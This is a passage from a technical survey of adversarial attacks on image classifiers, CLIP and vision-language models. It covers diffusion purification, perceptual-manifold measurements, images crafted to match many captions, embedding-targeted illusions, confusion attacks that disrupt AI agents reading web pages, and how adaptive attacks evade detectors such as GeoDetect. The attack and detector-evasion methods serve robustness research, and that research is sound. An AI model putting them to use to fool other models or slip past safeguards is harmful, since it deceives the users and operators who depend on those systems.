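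DiffPure still provides some protection. Its 42.75% accuracy under attack is close to the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, one of the few defences whose claimed robustness they couldn't reduce. Adding more noise improves protection but erases more of the image. In tests reported in *ADBM* (2024), raising the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 increased DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 42.16% to 49.02% but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 92.38% to 87.89%.

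The result also depends on how one counts random outcomes. Du and colleagues average the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each adversarial example. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that testing a random defence only once underestimates the risk, since an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If an image fools the system in 20% of runs, an average over 50 runs will probably count it as safe, but there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten submissions succeeds. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, report that the robustness of diffusion purification collapses once the evaluation accounts for randomness and resubmission.

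Kassis and colleagues also reject the usual explanation that purification projects adversarial examples onto the natural manifold. They prove that gradient-based attacks in effect target the diffusion model rather than the classifier, and steer its output towards an adversarial distribution. Du and colleagues show how much purification depends on the purifier's training data. With a diffusion model trained on food images, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 7.65%, compared with 35.48% for the same kind of model trained on CIFAR-10.

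Work on purification continued through 2026, with more demanding tests. *NADD* (2026) averages attack gradients over 20 random runs. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, and runs it with full gradients. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which purifies by minimising expected reconstruction error, even gives the attacker the random seed, but it estimates gradients with BPDA. BPDA performed so badly against DiffPure that PurSAMERE's robustness figures need to be confirmed with exact gradients.

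Räber and colleagues tested whether realism itself helps defend against attacks, using compression models that shrink an image and rebuild it. Some of these models learn to invent plausible detail, such as leaf texture, so the result looks natural. With the CRDR model in front of an ImageNet classifier, accuracy under their strongest adaptive attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255 was 21.18% in the realistic setting and 8.60% in the less realistic one. At 16/255, the figures were 7.98% and 4.10%. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic output makes attacks harder and that faulty gradients don't explain the difference. However, their attacks took 10 steps by default, compared with 50 to 100 for Du and colleagues, so longer attacks might reduce these accuracies.

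Defences that don't model natural images can also look strong until an attacker takes them into account. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40.0% against attackers who didn't know about the defence, and accuracy fell to 8.3% when the attacker optimised the perturbation through the compression. The test covered only 60 pages, but the uncertainty ranges (28.3–51.7% and 1.7–16.7%) don't overlap.

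## Images that image-text models accept and people do not

The attacks described so far mostly start from a natural picture and change it slightly. An optimiser that can start from any image and change every pixel by any amount finds other images that a model labels with confidence. For CLIP and ordinary classifiers, most of these images look like static.

### Measuring the set of accepted images

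Salvatore and colleagues define a model's perceptual manifold for a concept as the set of all inputs that the model confidently assigns to it. For a classifier and a class *c*, this is

$$\mathrm{PM}(c) = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

where *D* is the number of values in the image and *p* is the probability that the network outputs.

Despite its name, this set strictly has all *D* dimensions for any network, unlike the data manifold, which is a thin surface. If a network gives an image a probability of 0.95, it gives nearly the same probability to every image close enough to it, in any direction. Networks differ in how far and how evenly the set extends, which Salvatore and colleagues try to measure.

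Each of their samples starts as noise, with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1. The optimiser follows the gradient of log *p* upwards in small steps, keeping every value between 0 and 1, and stops as soon as *p* passes 0.9. The procedure doesn't limit how far the image moves from its starting point or reward realism.

They then find the main directions in which the samples vary, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and compute the participation ratio:

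$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Suppose three directions have variances 4, 1 and 1. The square of their sum is 6² = 36, the sum of their squares is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, and the ratio is 36/18 = 2. Three equal variances would give 3, and a single nonzero variance would give 1. The ratio is a count of directions that gives more weight to those with larger variance.

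CLIP compares images with captions, so for CLIP the researchers replaced the probability with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between the embeddings of the image and the caption. (The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) Photographs that match a short caption score only about 0.3, and static scores about 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3 would hardly exclude static. But a threshold of 0.6 also excludes ordinary photographs, so CLIP's perceptual manifold for "a photo of a bedroom" contains few if any of the bedroom photographs that people take.

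| Model | Values per image | Participation ratio, natural images | Participation ratio, accepted images | Nearest-neighbour estimate, natural images | Nearest-neighbour estimate, accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier without robust training | 3,072 | About 10 | About 3,060 | About 20 | At least 500 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 10–11 | About 2,650 | 21–23 | At least 412 |
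| CLIP, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | About 20 | Over 135,000 | About 45 | At least 3,450 |

CLIP's participation ratio was the same for a caption of random letters as for a real caption, and the samples for both looked like noise. The ratio therefore seems to reflect CLIP's image encoder and the search method more than any concept. This version of CLIP turns an image's 150,528 values into an embedding of 512 numbers, so whatever the caption, there are about 150,000 directions in which a tiny change to the image leaves the embedding almost unchanged.

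Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between machines and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If images could take two distinguishable values in each direction, there would be 1,024 possible images with 10 directions and about 10^921 with 3,060.

The study used natural photographs to stand in for the set of images people accept, without asking people which images they accept. But people also recognise a cat through faint static, which can alter the picture in any of the 3,072 directions. The human set is therefore larger than the photographs suggest and, in the strict sense, also has full dimension. The samples still show that these models confidently label a great many images in which people would see nothing.

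### Why a large accepted set might make a model fragile

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set this widespread must lie close to every image, so an attacker never has far to go. To illustrate, they model the perceptual manifold as a filled ellipsoid with *d* dimensions, placed at random in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

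where *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the *D* − *d* directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these, the image and the ellipsoid's centre are two random numbers between 0 and 1, whose expected squared difference is 1/6. In the remaining *d* directions, the image lies about √(*d*/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers a length *R* of that.

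With 3,072 values and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. For the full-dimensional ellipsoid, the formula gives about 11 because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. The squared distance between two random images is 512.

The ellipsoid's size matters as well as its dimension, since even a full-dimensional ball of radius 1 would be at a squared distance of about 468. The example also doesn't account for attacks of the usual size, because a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times as far as an attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image.

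The hypothesis predicts that networks with smaller perceptual manifolds are harder to fool. To test this, Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to more than 70%. The participation ratio, averaged over classes, fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, while the squared distance from static to the perceptual manifold rose from nearly zero to about 600. They found the same trends on ImageNet.

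In the most robust networks, some samples also began to look like their class. For a network with 71% accuracy under attack, people can recognise the horse, dog and deer samples, whose participation ratios were 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% accuracy under attack produced no recognisable samples, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The frog ratio is almost as high as for a network with no robustness, so the ratio doesn't always distinguish a moderately robust network from a fragile one.

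### Cause or accompaniment?

The correlation could come from the sampling method. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting image, so the search stops while the image is still almost pure static. A million images of pure static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and the fragile network's samples had a ratio of about 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues also found that these samples have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, whereas natural images have much more power in coarse patterns than in fine ones.

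The search has to travel farther when the network is robust, so the image can lose more of its resemblance to static. Suppose that for two networks the search adds variation in the same ten directions, independently of the starting static, whose total variance is 256. The participation ratio is 3,058 if the added variance totals 1 and 122 if it totals 100, a difference due only to the distance travelled. Robustness may therefore lower the participation ratio by requiring a longer search.

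Starting the search from photographs would help to separate the two explanations. Salvatore and colleagues did this for the "truck" class and found that the distances were slightly shorter than from static but varied across networks in much the same way. So the short distances don't occur only when the search starts from static. They did not report the participation ratio for this test. For a fragile network, the samples would be barely altered photographs, so their ratio would presumably be close to that of photographs, about 10. The same perceptual manifold could then appear to have 10 dimensions or 3,060, depending on where the search began.

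None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension of its perceptual manifold. Training a network to do so and then attacking it would provide much better evidence of cause. For now, the safest reading is that adversarial training makes networks harder to fool and also changes which images a search starting from static finds.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give some support to this reading in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They also started from white noise, but changed it until a network's internal activations matched those for a particular photograph. People then assigned each resulting image to one of 16 categories. When the activations were matched at the last stages of standard networks, people did little better than guessing, although the networks recognised these images as well as they recognised the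 photographs.

Adversarial training made the images easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and human recognition was 0.73, but mainly because the adversarially trained group differed from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes the images more recognisable. They measured recognition rather than dimension, so their results bear only indirectly on the participation ratio.

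### A different search finds recognisable pictures

The search method also affects whether the results look like noise. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimised images to match captions in CLIP and obtained recognisable volcanoes, city streets and national flags. They used no image generator and didn't retrain CLIP. (Fort is also one of the researchers behind the perceptual manifold study.)

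They built each image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel to 224 × 224, and enlarged every layer to full size before adding them:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here *P*ᵣ is the layer with *r* × *r* pixels, and the tanh function keeps every value between 0 and 1. The optimiser adjusts all the layers at once. Changing one pixel of a coarse layer alters a large patch of the image, so broad shapes become easy to produce. At each step, the optimiser also averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each shifted at random by up to 56 pixels and with noise added. This averaging does little to reinforce a fine pattern that works only at exact pixel positions.

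Optimising the pixels directly gave noise. Adding the shifts, the noise and two more CLIP models produced some structure, but a coherent picture appeared only when the layers were added too. The finished images had a frequency spectrum like that of photographs. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why the method works so well. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopted the method after images made by a simpler one transferred poorly.

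CLIP therefore gives high similarity to both recognisable pictures and noise, and a search that starts from static finds the noise. Neither method samples evenly from all the images that CLIP accepts, so neither can show what share people would recognise. Recognisable pictures may also fall below the threshold of 0.6.

Feather and colleagues tried a related change, adding a preference for smooth images to the search on a standard network. People recognised the resulting images more often, but less often than images from an adversarially trained network. The researchers generally avoided such preferences because they make a model look more human-like than it is, but they are useful to an attacker who wants a plausible image.

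### One image for many captions

A single image can match many unrelated captions at once. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for such images by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\min_{k}\, s(x, c_k)$$

where *s* is the cosine similarity between image *x* and caption *cₖ*. Each step improves the match with whichever caption currently fits worst, so the search can't succeed by matching a few captions very well and ignoring the others.

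The first test used the titles of ten famous paintings. The paintings scored about 0.3 with their own titles, and static scored below 0.2. One image optimised from random pixels scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles. A second image started from an existing picture, with changes of up to 15/255 allowed per pixel, nearly twice the usual cap. It scored 0.45 to 0.49 and still resembled the original, although it had visible unnatural patterns. Caps of 10/255 or less gave poor results.

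The third method searched the latent space of the decoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using only the scores that CLIP returned and no access to its internals. Its images were unrecognisable too. The decoder was trained on real pictures, but the search could set 7,056 numbers freely, and most settings don't correspond to a natural picture. The full generator uses a diffusion process to choose good settings, which the attack left out. Searching a latent space, as Stutz and colleagues did for letters and digits, therefore doesn't ensure realism by itself.

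The results for 25 ImageNet classes show how little the captions constrain the image. The table gives the share of real validation photographs that scored lower with their own class name than the single fooling image did with that same name.

| Method | The 25 targeted classes | The other 975 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Free search from random pixels | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Changes of up to 15/255 to a picture | 99.76% | 88.63% |
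| Search through a decoder | 97.92% | 74.02% |

One such image could become the top result for many different searches in an image search engine built on CLIP. Freiberger and colleagues also fooled the newer image-text models BLIP and SigLIP.

One image can match so many captions because the captions' embeddings are similar to one another. Suppose *n* captions all have a similarity of 0.5 with each other. Their average direction has a similarity of √((1 + 0.5(*n* − 1))/*n*) with each caption, which is 0.74 for 10 captions and 0.71 for 100, so adding captions lowers the similarity only slightly. Photographs don't reach this average direction because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap. Freiberger and colleagues suspected that only images off the data manifold could cross this gap.

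In *FoCLIP*, a follow-up that reached still higher scores, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) maximised the average similarity with all the captions while penalising uneven scores and pixel values outside a chosen range. Starting from a painting of sunflowers, they reached an average of nearly 0.66 over the ten painting titles, and 0.709 for the "Mona Lisa". This image would pass a threshold of 0.6 for several concepts at once, which can't happen in a classifier whose probabilities must add up to 1. Chen and colleagues say that their images keep high visual quality, but they support this with example pictures rather than human ratings, and the pixel-value penalty doesn't require an image to look natural.

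### Teaching a model to reject unnatural images

Both groups could detect their own images. Freiberger and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the altered pictures with 99.01% accuracy. Chen and colleagues noticed that converting their images to greyscale reduced the similarity scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals. A detector based on this drop was 91% accurate, although they seem to have adjusted its thresholds on the images they tested it on.

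They argue that an attacker would struggle to keep the score high while keeping the drop small, but they didn't test this. An attacker could search among grey images, which the conversion leaves unchanged. A grey image of 336 × 336 pixels still has 112,896 values to adjust, so the attack would probably succeed.

Freiberger and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to a defense. They retrained CLIP to match static and fooling images with an "off-manifold" label instead of any real class, and updated the fooling image throughout training. After retraining, the original fooling image and static scored well below real photographs. But a new fooling image made against the retrained model scored about as high as the photographs.

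Language models that accept images don't need a special label, because they can describe static as static. Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, tried to prevent this. Their attack makes a model as uncertain as possible about the first word of its answer. They measured uncertainty by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of word or word piece *v*, among the 50 most likely. If one word is certain, *H* is 0, and if all 50 are equally likely, it is 3.9. They started from a screenshot of a website and maximised the average entropy over small open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families.

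With no limit on the change, the best setting raised the entropy to an average of 5.08 times the baseline across four models that the attacker had full access to. The baseline was the clean screenshot or the screenshot with random noise, whichever gave the higher entropy. Changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, about 2.5/255, raised it to 2.30 times the baseline. Random noise hardly affected the models even when its size was unlimited, so the noise has to be chosen to confuse them, not just look unnatural.

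The attack was much weaker on models it hadn't been optimised for. On open models from a different family, unlimited changes to the image raised the entropy to 1.65 times the baseline, and small changes raised it to 1.13 times. Hoscilowicz and Janicki also asked commercial models to describe the images. When the changes were small, every model described the website correctly. When the changes were unlimited, GPT-5.1 described a football match, OpenAI's o3 described an educational display about cells, and Gemini 3.0 replied that the picture appeared to be "corrupted static or noise". Grok 4 called it a jailbreak image, meaning one designed to get around a model's safety rules, and refused to help.

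Gemini's answer was correct, so this image wasn't an adversarial example for Gemini. Grok detected that something was wrong, but its refusal would still suit a website owner who wants to keep AI agents out, which is one use that Hoscilowicz and Janicki propose. The tests of commercial models report individual replies rather than success rates, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The tests also don't show whether Gemini would recognise static optimised against it. The retrained CLIP rejected the kind of static it had been retrained on, but did not reject new static optimised to fool it.

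## Where small perturbations land in image-text models

A model that has learned to reject static can still misread a photograph after an attacker changes each pixel by a few brightness levels. To find out why, researchers look at the embedding the model computes from the altered image.

Embeddings of natural photographs occupy only part of the embedding space, so an embedding can be off-manifold too. But an off-manifold image doesn't always have an off-manifold embedding. Suppose a picture has two values, *a* and *b*, and natural pictures have *a* between 0 and 1 and *b* equal to 0. An encoder turns each picture into the single number *a* + 10*b*. The pictures (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.04) are both off the manifold. The first has an embedding of 2.5, which no natural picture has. The second has an embedding of 0.9, the same as the natural picture (0.9, 0), so no test of the embedding could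 reveal the alteration.

A natural picture cannot have an off-manifold embedding if the natural region is defined as containing the embedding of every natural picture. In practice, though, researchers estimate the region from a sample. If the sample contained only pictures with *a* below 0.8, the natural picture (0.95, 0) would seem to have an off-manifold embedding.

### Attacks on one input and on both

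An attacker can alter the image, the text or both. Sep-Attack, the simplest joint attack, chooses each alteration independently. Against CLIP, it adds noise that moves the image's embedding away from its original position, and replaces a word to move the text's embedding as far as possible. Zhang and colleagues tested such attacks on captioned photographs from the Flickr30k dataset. When CLIP had to find the right caption for a photograph, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time with one word replaced, 56.2% with image noise of up to 2/255, and 64.0% with both.

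Separate alterations to the image and text can also offset each other, because in a fused model each one shifts the combined embedding. Two shifts of length 1 add up to 1.73 if they are 60 degrees apart, but only 0.52 if they are 150 degrees apart. Zhang and colleagues found angles ranging from 0 to 180 degrees. On visual entailment, attacking the image alone succeeded against ALBEF 77.30% of the time, compared with 70.57% for separate attacks on both image and text.

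Their own method, Co-Attack, replaces a word first, because words can't change gradually, and then looks for image noise that works well with the new text. For CLIP, the noise maximises

$$L\big(E_I(x'),\,E_I(x)\big) + \alpha\, L\big(E_I(x'),\,E_T(t')\big)$$

where *E*_I and *E*_T are the image and text encoders, *x* and *x′* are the original and altered images, *t′* is the altered text, and *L* grows as two embeddings become more different. With α = 3, the success rate rose to 79.27% on entailment and to 73.8% on CLIP's caption search. Neither term specifies where the image's embedding should end up. A region far from all natural images suits this attack as well as the embedding of some other photograph.

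The effect of image noise depends heavily on the encoder. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) reports how well Sep-Attack examples designed on TCL, a fused model similar to ALBEF, work on TCL and other models. In caption retrieval, image noise succeeded 45.10% of the time on TCL, but only 3.86% on ALBEF and 7.12% on CLIP. Replacing a word succeeded 9.48% of the time on TCL, 9.91% on ALBEF and 25.89% on CLIP. Noise that displaces an embedding in one model may therefore have little effect on another, while a new word changes the text every model receives and sometimes the caption's meaning.

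Attackers have less control over a text's embedding because it has to come from actual words. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) discuss an earlier attack that first optimised an ideal text embedding and then looked for a word to match it. They argue that the mismatch between the two can weaken the attack. Their method uses real words from the start. It hides each word of a sentence in turn to measure how much the embedding changes, tries the most influential words in other sentences, and keeps those that cause the largest shifts. The attacker can then insert the same word into any caption and add a single noise pattern to any image.

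### Aligning an image with an unrelated text

An attacker can also choose where the embedding lands. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) altered images and sounds so that their embeddings matched those of unrelated texts, and called the results adversarial illusions. The attack uses projected gradient descent to maximise alignment, their term for the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. They tested it on ImageBind, which embeds images, text, sound and other kinds of input in one space.

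| Image and text | Average alignment | Share of images given that text as their label |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, unaltered | 0.29 | 67% |
| Unrelated, unaltered | 0.09 | 0% |
| Unrelated, altered by up to 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% |
| Unrelated, altered by up to 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Unrelated, altered by up to 8/255 | 0.92 | 100% |

The alignment of matching pairs has a standard deviation of 0.05, so 0.92 is more than 12 standard deviations above their average. An image embedding this close to a text embedding is almost certainly outside the region that natural images occupy. The pattern is similar for sound in ImageBind, where recordings had an average alignment of 0.21 with their own captions, but altered recordings reached 0.86 with unrelated captions.

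But an attack can succeed with lower alignment. In another experiment, the attacker could submit images to the encoder but couldn't see its internals, and stopped searching once the altered image received the wrong label. The average alignment was 0.26, slightly below that of matching pairs, and 98% of the attacks on ImageBind succeeded. A check for unusually high alignment would miss most of these images. An image generator given these embeddings hardly ever drew the attacker's target. When a longer search raised the alignment to 0.37, the attack on the generator still succeeded only 38% of the time.

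The altered pictures remained recognisable to a separate classifier. With changes of up to 16/255, it gave 77% of them their original label, compared with 85% before the attack, and gave none of them the attacker's label. When a generator drew new pictures from the ImageBind embeddings of the same altered images, 64% of its pictures showed the attacker's target and none showed the original subject. The embedding had moved to a new meaning while the image kept its old one. (A classifier's answers are only indirect evidence of what people would see, and a recognisable picture can still be off the image manifold.)

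The same altered image can also land in different places in different models. Illusions made on a transformer version of CLIP always worked on ImageBind, which builds on such a version, but only 1% worked on AudioCLIP, which builds on a convolutional version. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues optimised the noise against both versions at once, 90% of the illusions worked on AudioCLIP and all still worked on ImageBind.

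### GeoDetect and its assumptions

If attacks push embeddings out of the natural region, a detector could look for embeddings unusually far from those of clean images. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a detector and proposes a theory of why it should work.

The theory starts from anisotropy, which means that embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured this in several image-text models and in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and found that the variation was concentrated in fewer directions in the image-text models. They then assume that clean and adversarial embeddings both follow normal distributions, and derive an optimal adversarial version of a clean embedding *z*:

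$$z' = \lambda\,(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} z$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean embeddings, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. In a direction where clean embeddings have variance *v*, the formula multiplies the embedding's component by λ/(*v* + λ). Components in common directions, where *v* is large, shrink a lot, and those in rare directions hardly change. With variances of 4 and 0.01 and λ = 1, the embedding (2, 0.1) becomes (0.4, 0.099).

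Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that attacks suppress the part of the embedding tangent to the manifold and amplify the normal part. But in the example, the normal part doesn't grow, so the new point is no farther from the horizontal axis than the old one. The conclusion makes more sense if only an embedding's direction matters, as when CLIP compares an image with a caption. Rescaling the new embedding to the length of the original gives (1.94, 0.48), which is nearly five times as far from the axis as the original.

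The formula is also an odd way to maximise the attacker's objective, (*z′* − *z*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*z′* − *z*). This measure of change gives the most weight to movement in rare directions, but the formula moves the embedding mainly in common ones.

The main theorem is that an adversarial embedding is, on average, farther from a random clean embedding than the original was. It assumes that clean embeddings lie within a distance α of the manifold and adversarial ones at least γ away, with γ more than three times α, so it assumes much of the separation that the detector relies on. The theorem needs a further condition to rule out attacks that move an embedding off the manifold but closer, on average, to the clean embeddings. For example, suppose clean embeddings are spread evenly along a line from (−10, 0) to (10, 0), and an attack moves one from (10, 0) to (0, 1). The embedding has left the line, but its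 average distance from clean embeddings has fallen from 10 to about 5.2 because it is now near the middle.

Measurements on CLIP support the general idea better than the proof does. Adversarial embeddings had a larger share of their length in the rarest directions. They were also harder to rebuild from the ten most common directions, although ten is probably too few to describe natural photographs. But the clean and adversarial distributions differed most in the 20 or so most common directions, so the attacks also shifted embeddings along directions in which natural ones vary.

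### Where detection works and where it fails

GeoDetect can use any of four scores. The simplest is the average distance from an image's embedding to its ten nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. Another is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues had used on ordinary classifiers. The remaining two are a density estimate and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding is from the average, scaled by how much embeddings usually vary in each direction.

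Nearest-neighbour distance detected attacks of up to 8/255 on a convolutional version of CLIP with an AUC of at least 99.65% on all five classification datasets. An existing detector based on CLIP's similarity scores had AUCs from 41% to 96% on the same datasets. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used examples of the same attacks they tested to set the thresholds and train the LID detector, which makes the task easier than detecting an unfamiliar attack.

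The table shows AUC on Flickr30k for Sep-Attack and an adaptive version of it. The adaptive version adds a penalty for a high detection score and optimises it on a different batch of clean images from the one the detector uses.

| Model and target of the attack | Neighbour distance, ordinary attack | Neighbour distance, adaptive attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
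| CLIP, transformer version | 100% | 61.16% | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| CLIP, convolutional version | 99.99% | 67.82% | 98.45% | 83.81% |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 99.75% | 51.38% | 94.99% | 71.78% |
| ALBEF, fused embedding | 54.84% | 49.82% | 74.26% | 89.83% |
| TCL, fused embedding | 32.89% | 50.57% | 84.72% | 91.83% |

Even ordinary attacks were hard to detect when they targeted the fused embedding. The neighbour score uses only the image encoder's output, so it can miss an attack that takes effect later, when the model combines image and text. The LID detector, which also uses the fused layers, did better. For TCL, the neighbour score did worse than guessing because the attacked images usually had closer neighbours than the clean ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The dataset also matters, since on CIFAR-10 all four scores detected attacks on ALBEF's fused embedding with an AUC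 above 99%.

Under adaptive attacks, GeoDetect's nearest-neighbour distance score fell to between 50% and 68% on Flickr30k and reached at most about 74% on COCO, another set of captioned photographs. These results don't support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' description of GeoDetect as robust to such attacks. LID did better in most tests, but fell to 31.56% on the transformer version of CLIP, where the detector scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

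LID's better results may be partly due to a weak attack. The adaptive attacker estimated LID from 20 neighbours, but the detector for CLIP used 100, so the attacker minimised a different quantity from the one the detector computed. For the fused embeddings, LID detected the adaptive attack more easily than the ordinary one. An attacker would use the ordinary attack there, so the lower detection figures for that attack are the relevant ones.

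Natural images can also score as unusual. When set to catch 95% of the attacks on ALBEF's image embeddings, the LID detector also flagged 36% of the unaltered COCO photographs.

### The modality gap

CLIP embeds images and texts in the same space, so the geometry includes an image's position relative to text embeddings as well as its distance from clean image embeddings. Although training pulls each image towards its caption, image and text embeddings remain in separate regions. Weixin Liang and colleagues described this separation, called the modality gap, in 2022.

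Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explain how the gap between image and text embeddings can survive training. A caption only has to be closer to its image than the other captions are, so the two don't have to coincide. Before training, image embeddings form one tight cluster and text embeddings another. Chowers and colleagues prove that training first removes the variation within each cluster along the line between the clusters. After that, under conditions that held approximately late in their simulations, training no longer moves the embeddings along that line and matches images with captions only in the other directions.

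The gap makes the model's answers less stable. Suppose two captions are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and an image is above them at (0.2, 3). The image is closer to the right-hand caption. If noise raises the left caption by 0.1 and lowers the right one by 0.1, the image becomes closer to the left caption and the answer changes. For an image at (0.2, 1), where the gap is smaller, the same noise leaves the answer unchanged.

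Chowers and colleagues narrow the gap in trained models by shifting all the text embeddings towards the images, in a direction perpendicular to the differences among the texts. Every caption's squared distance from a given image then changes by the same amount, so the nearest caption stays the same. In their tests, the shift did not change accuracy on clean inputs, but it made answers more stable when the text embeddings contained random noise or the embeddings were stored with less numerical precision. It also improved accuracy on rephrased texts.

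These tests did not include adversarial images, and the method shouldn't help against them, because the shift preserves the nearest caption for any image embedding. An altered image that matches the wrong caption before the shift will still match it afterwards.

The gap does affect how well some image attacks work. Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, studied attacks that align an image with a chosen text, as adversarial illusions do. They define the modality axis *ĝ* as the direction from the average image embedding to the average text embedding, and maximise

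$$\langle z', t\rangle + \lambda\,\langle t - z',\, \hat g\rangle$$

where *z′* is the embedding of the altered image, *t* is the embedding of the target text, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. Since *t* is fixed, this amounts to aligning the image with *t* − λ*ĝ*, which is the target text shifted towards the images. They set λ so that altered images have the same average position along the axis as unaltered ones.

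In tests on CLIP, an attack that only maximised alignment made two programs that write captions from image embeddings describe the target 44.0% and 55.7% of the time. Adding a term to keep the embedding on the images' side of the modality gap raised these rates to 57.4% and 64.9%, while replacing the modality axis with a random direction reduced them to 37.1% and 48.6%. Keeping the embedding on that side therefore made the attack stronger, at least for captioning. A larger λ gave a lower peak.

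A captioner trained on text embeddings was also easier to fool from the image side (72.0%) than from the text side (57.4%). This suggests that the same gap in the image-trained captioners is not simply due to captioners working best on the kind of embedding they saw in training.

The extra term's benefit depended on the task. CLIP's classifications were equally easy to control with or without it. On ImageBind, it helped attacks on captioning and image generation at every level of alignment compared, but made attacks on image retrieval less successful at five of nine levels. Sawai and Zhou allowed changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual cap. For the CLIP results, they picked each attack's best level of alignment after seeing the outcomes.

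The results show that an attack can become more effective as its embedding becomes more normal along the modality axis. The embedding may still be off the manifold, because it can be abnormal in the other 511 directions of this version of CLIP.

### Random changes as a test of fragility

Researchers can also study an altered image's embedding by making random changes to the image. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tried this on LLaVA, which passes CLIP's image embeddings to a language model. A strong attack of up to 8/255 reduced LLaVA's score for captioning COCO photographs from 121.30 to 1.63 and its average accuracy on questions about images from 54.55% to zero.

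Adding random noise to the attacked images restored much of this performance and had little effect on clean images. Malik and colleagues call the result comparable to that of models with adversarially trained encoders, but those models' average caption scores under the same attack ranged from about 7 to 44, compared with about 1 for the standard encoder. The noise still helped when the attacker prepared for it by averaging the loss over many noisy copies, but it failed against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

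The noise also moved the embeddings of attacked images back towards those of the clean images, with cosine similarity rising from 0.53 to 0.71 as the noise grew stronger. For an adversarially trained model, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise. Malik and colleagues conclude that attacks push embeddings into a fragile region off the manifold, and that noise returns them to the natural region.

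The noise moved the picture's embedding closer to that of the clean photograph but made the picture itself less natural, because random noise moves nearly any picture farther from natural photographs.

However, an adversarial example can be fragile even when it lies on a manifold. An attack searches for pixel changes that together have an unusually large effect. A random change will usually weaken that effect, whether or not the image or its embedding lies on a manifold.

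A test by Sawai and Zhou helps separate these explanations. They measured how similar an image's embedding stays after random changes such as blurring, JPEG compression and small rotations. The average similarity was 0.91 for clean images, 0.38 for images altered by their attack and 0.32 for images altered by alignment alone. After mirroring, the similarity was 0.97 for clean images and 0.44 and 0.40, respectively, for the two attacked sets. A mirrored photograph is generally as natural as the original, so mirroring an altered image should leave it about as far from natural images as before. Its distance from the image manifold therefore can't explain why the embedding moved. The noise probably worked only in the exact arrangement the attacker had optimised.

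Attackers can make an embedding less fragile. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues compressed their illusions as JPEG files, the success rate on ImageBind fell from 100% to 5%. When they then included an approximation of the compression in the attack, the success rate on compressed images rose to 88%.

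## Measuring how realistic a text is

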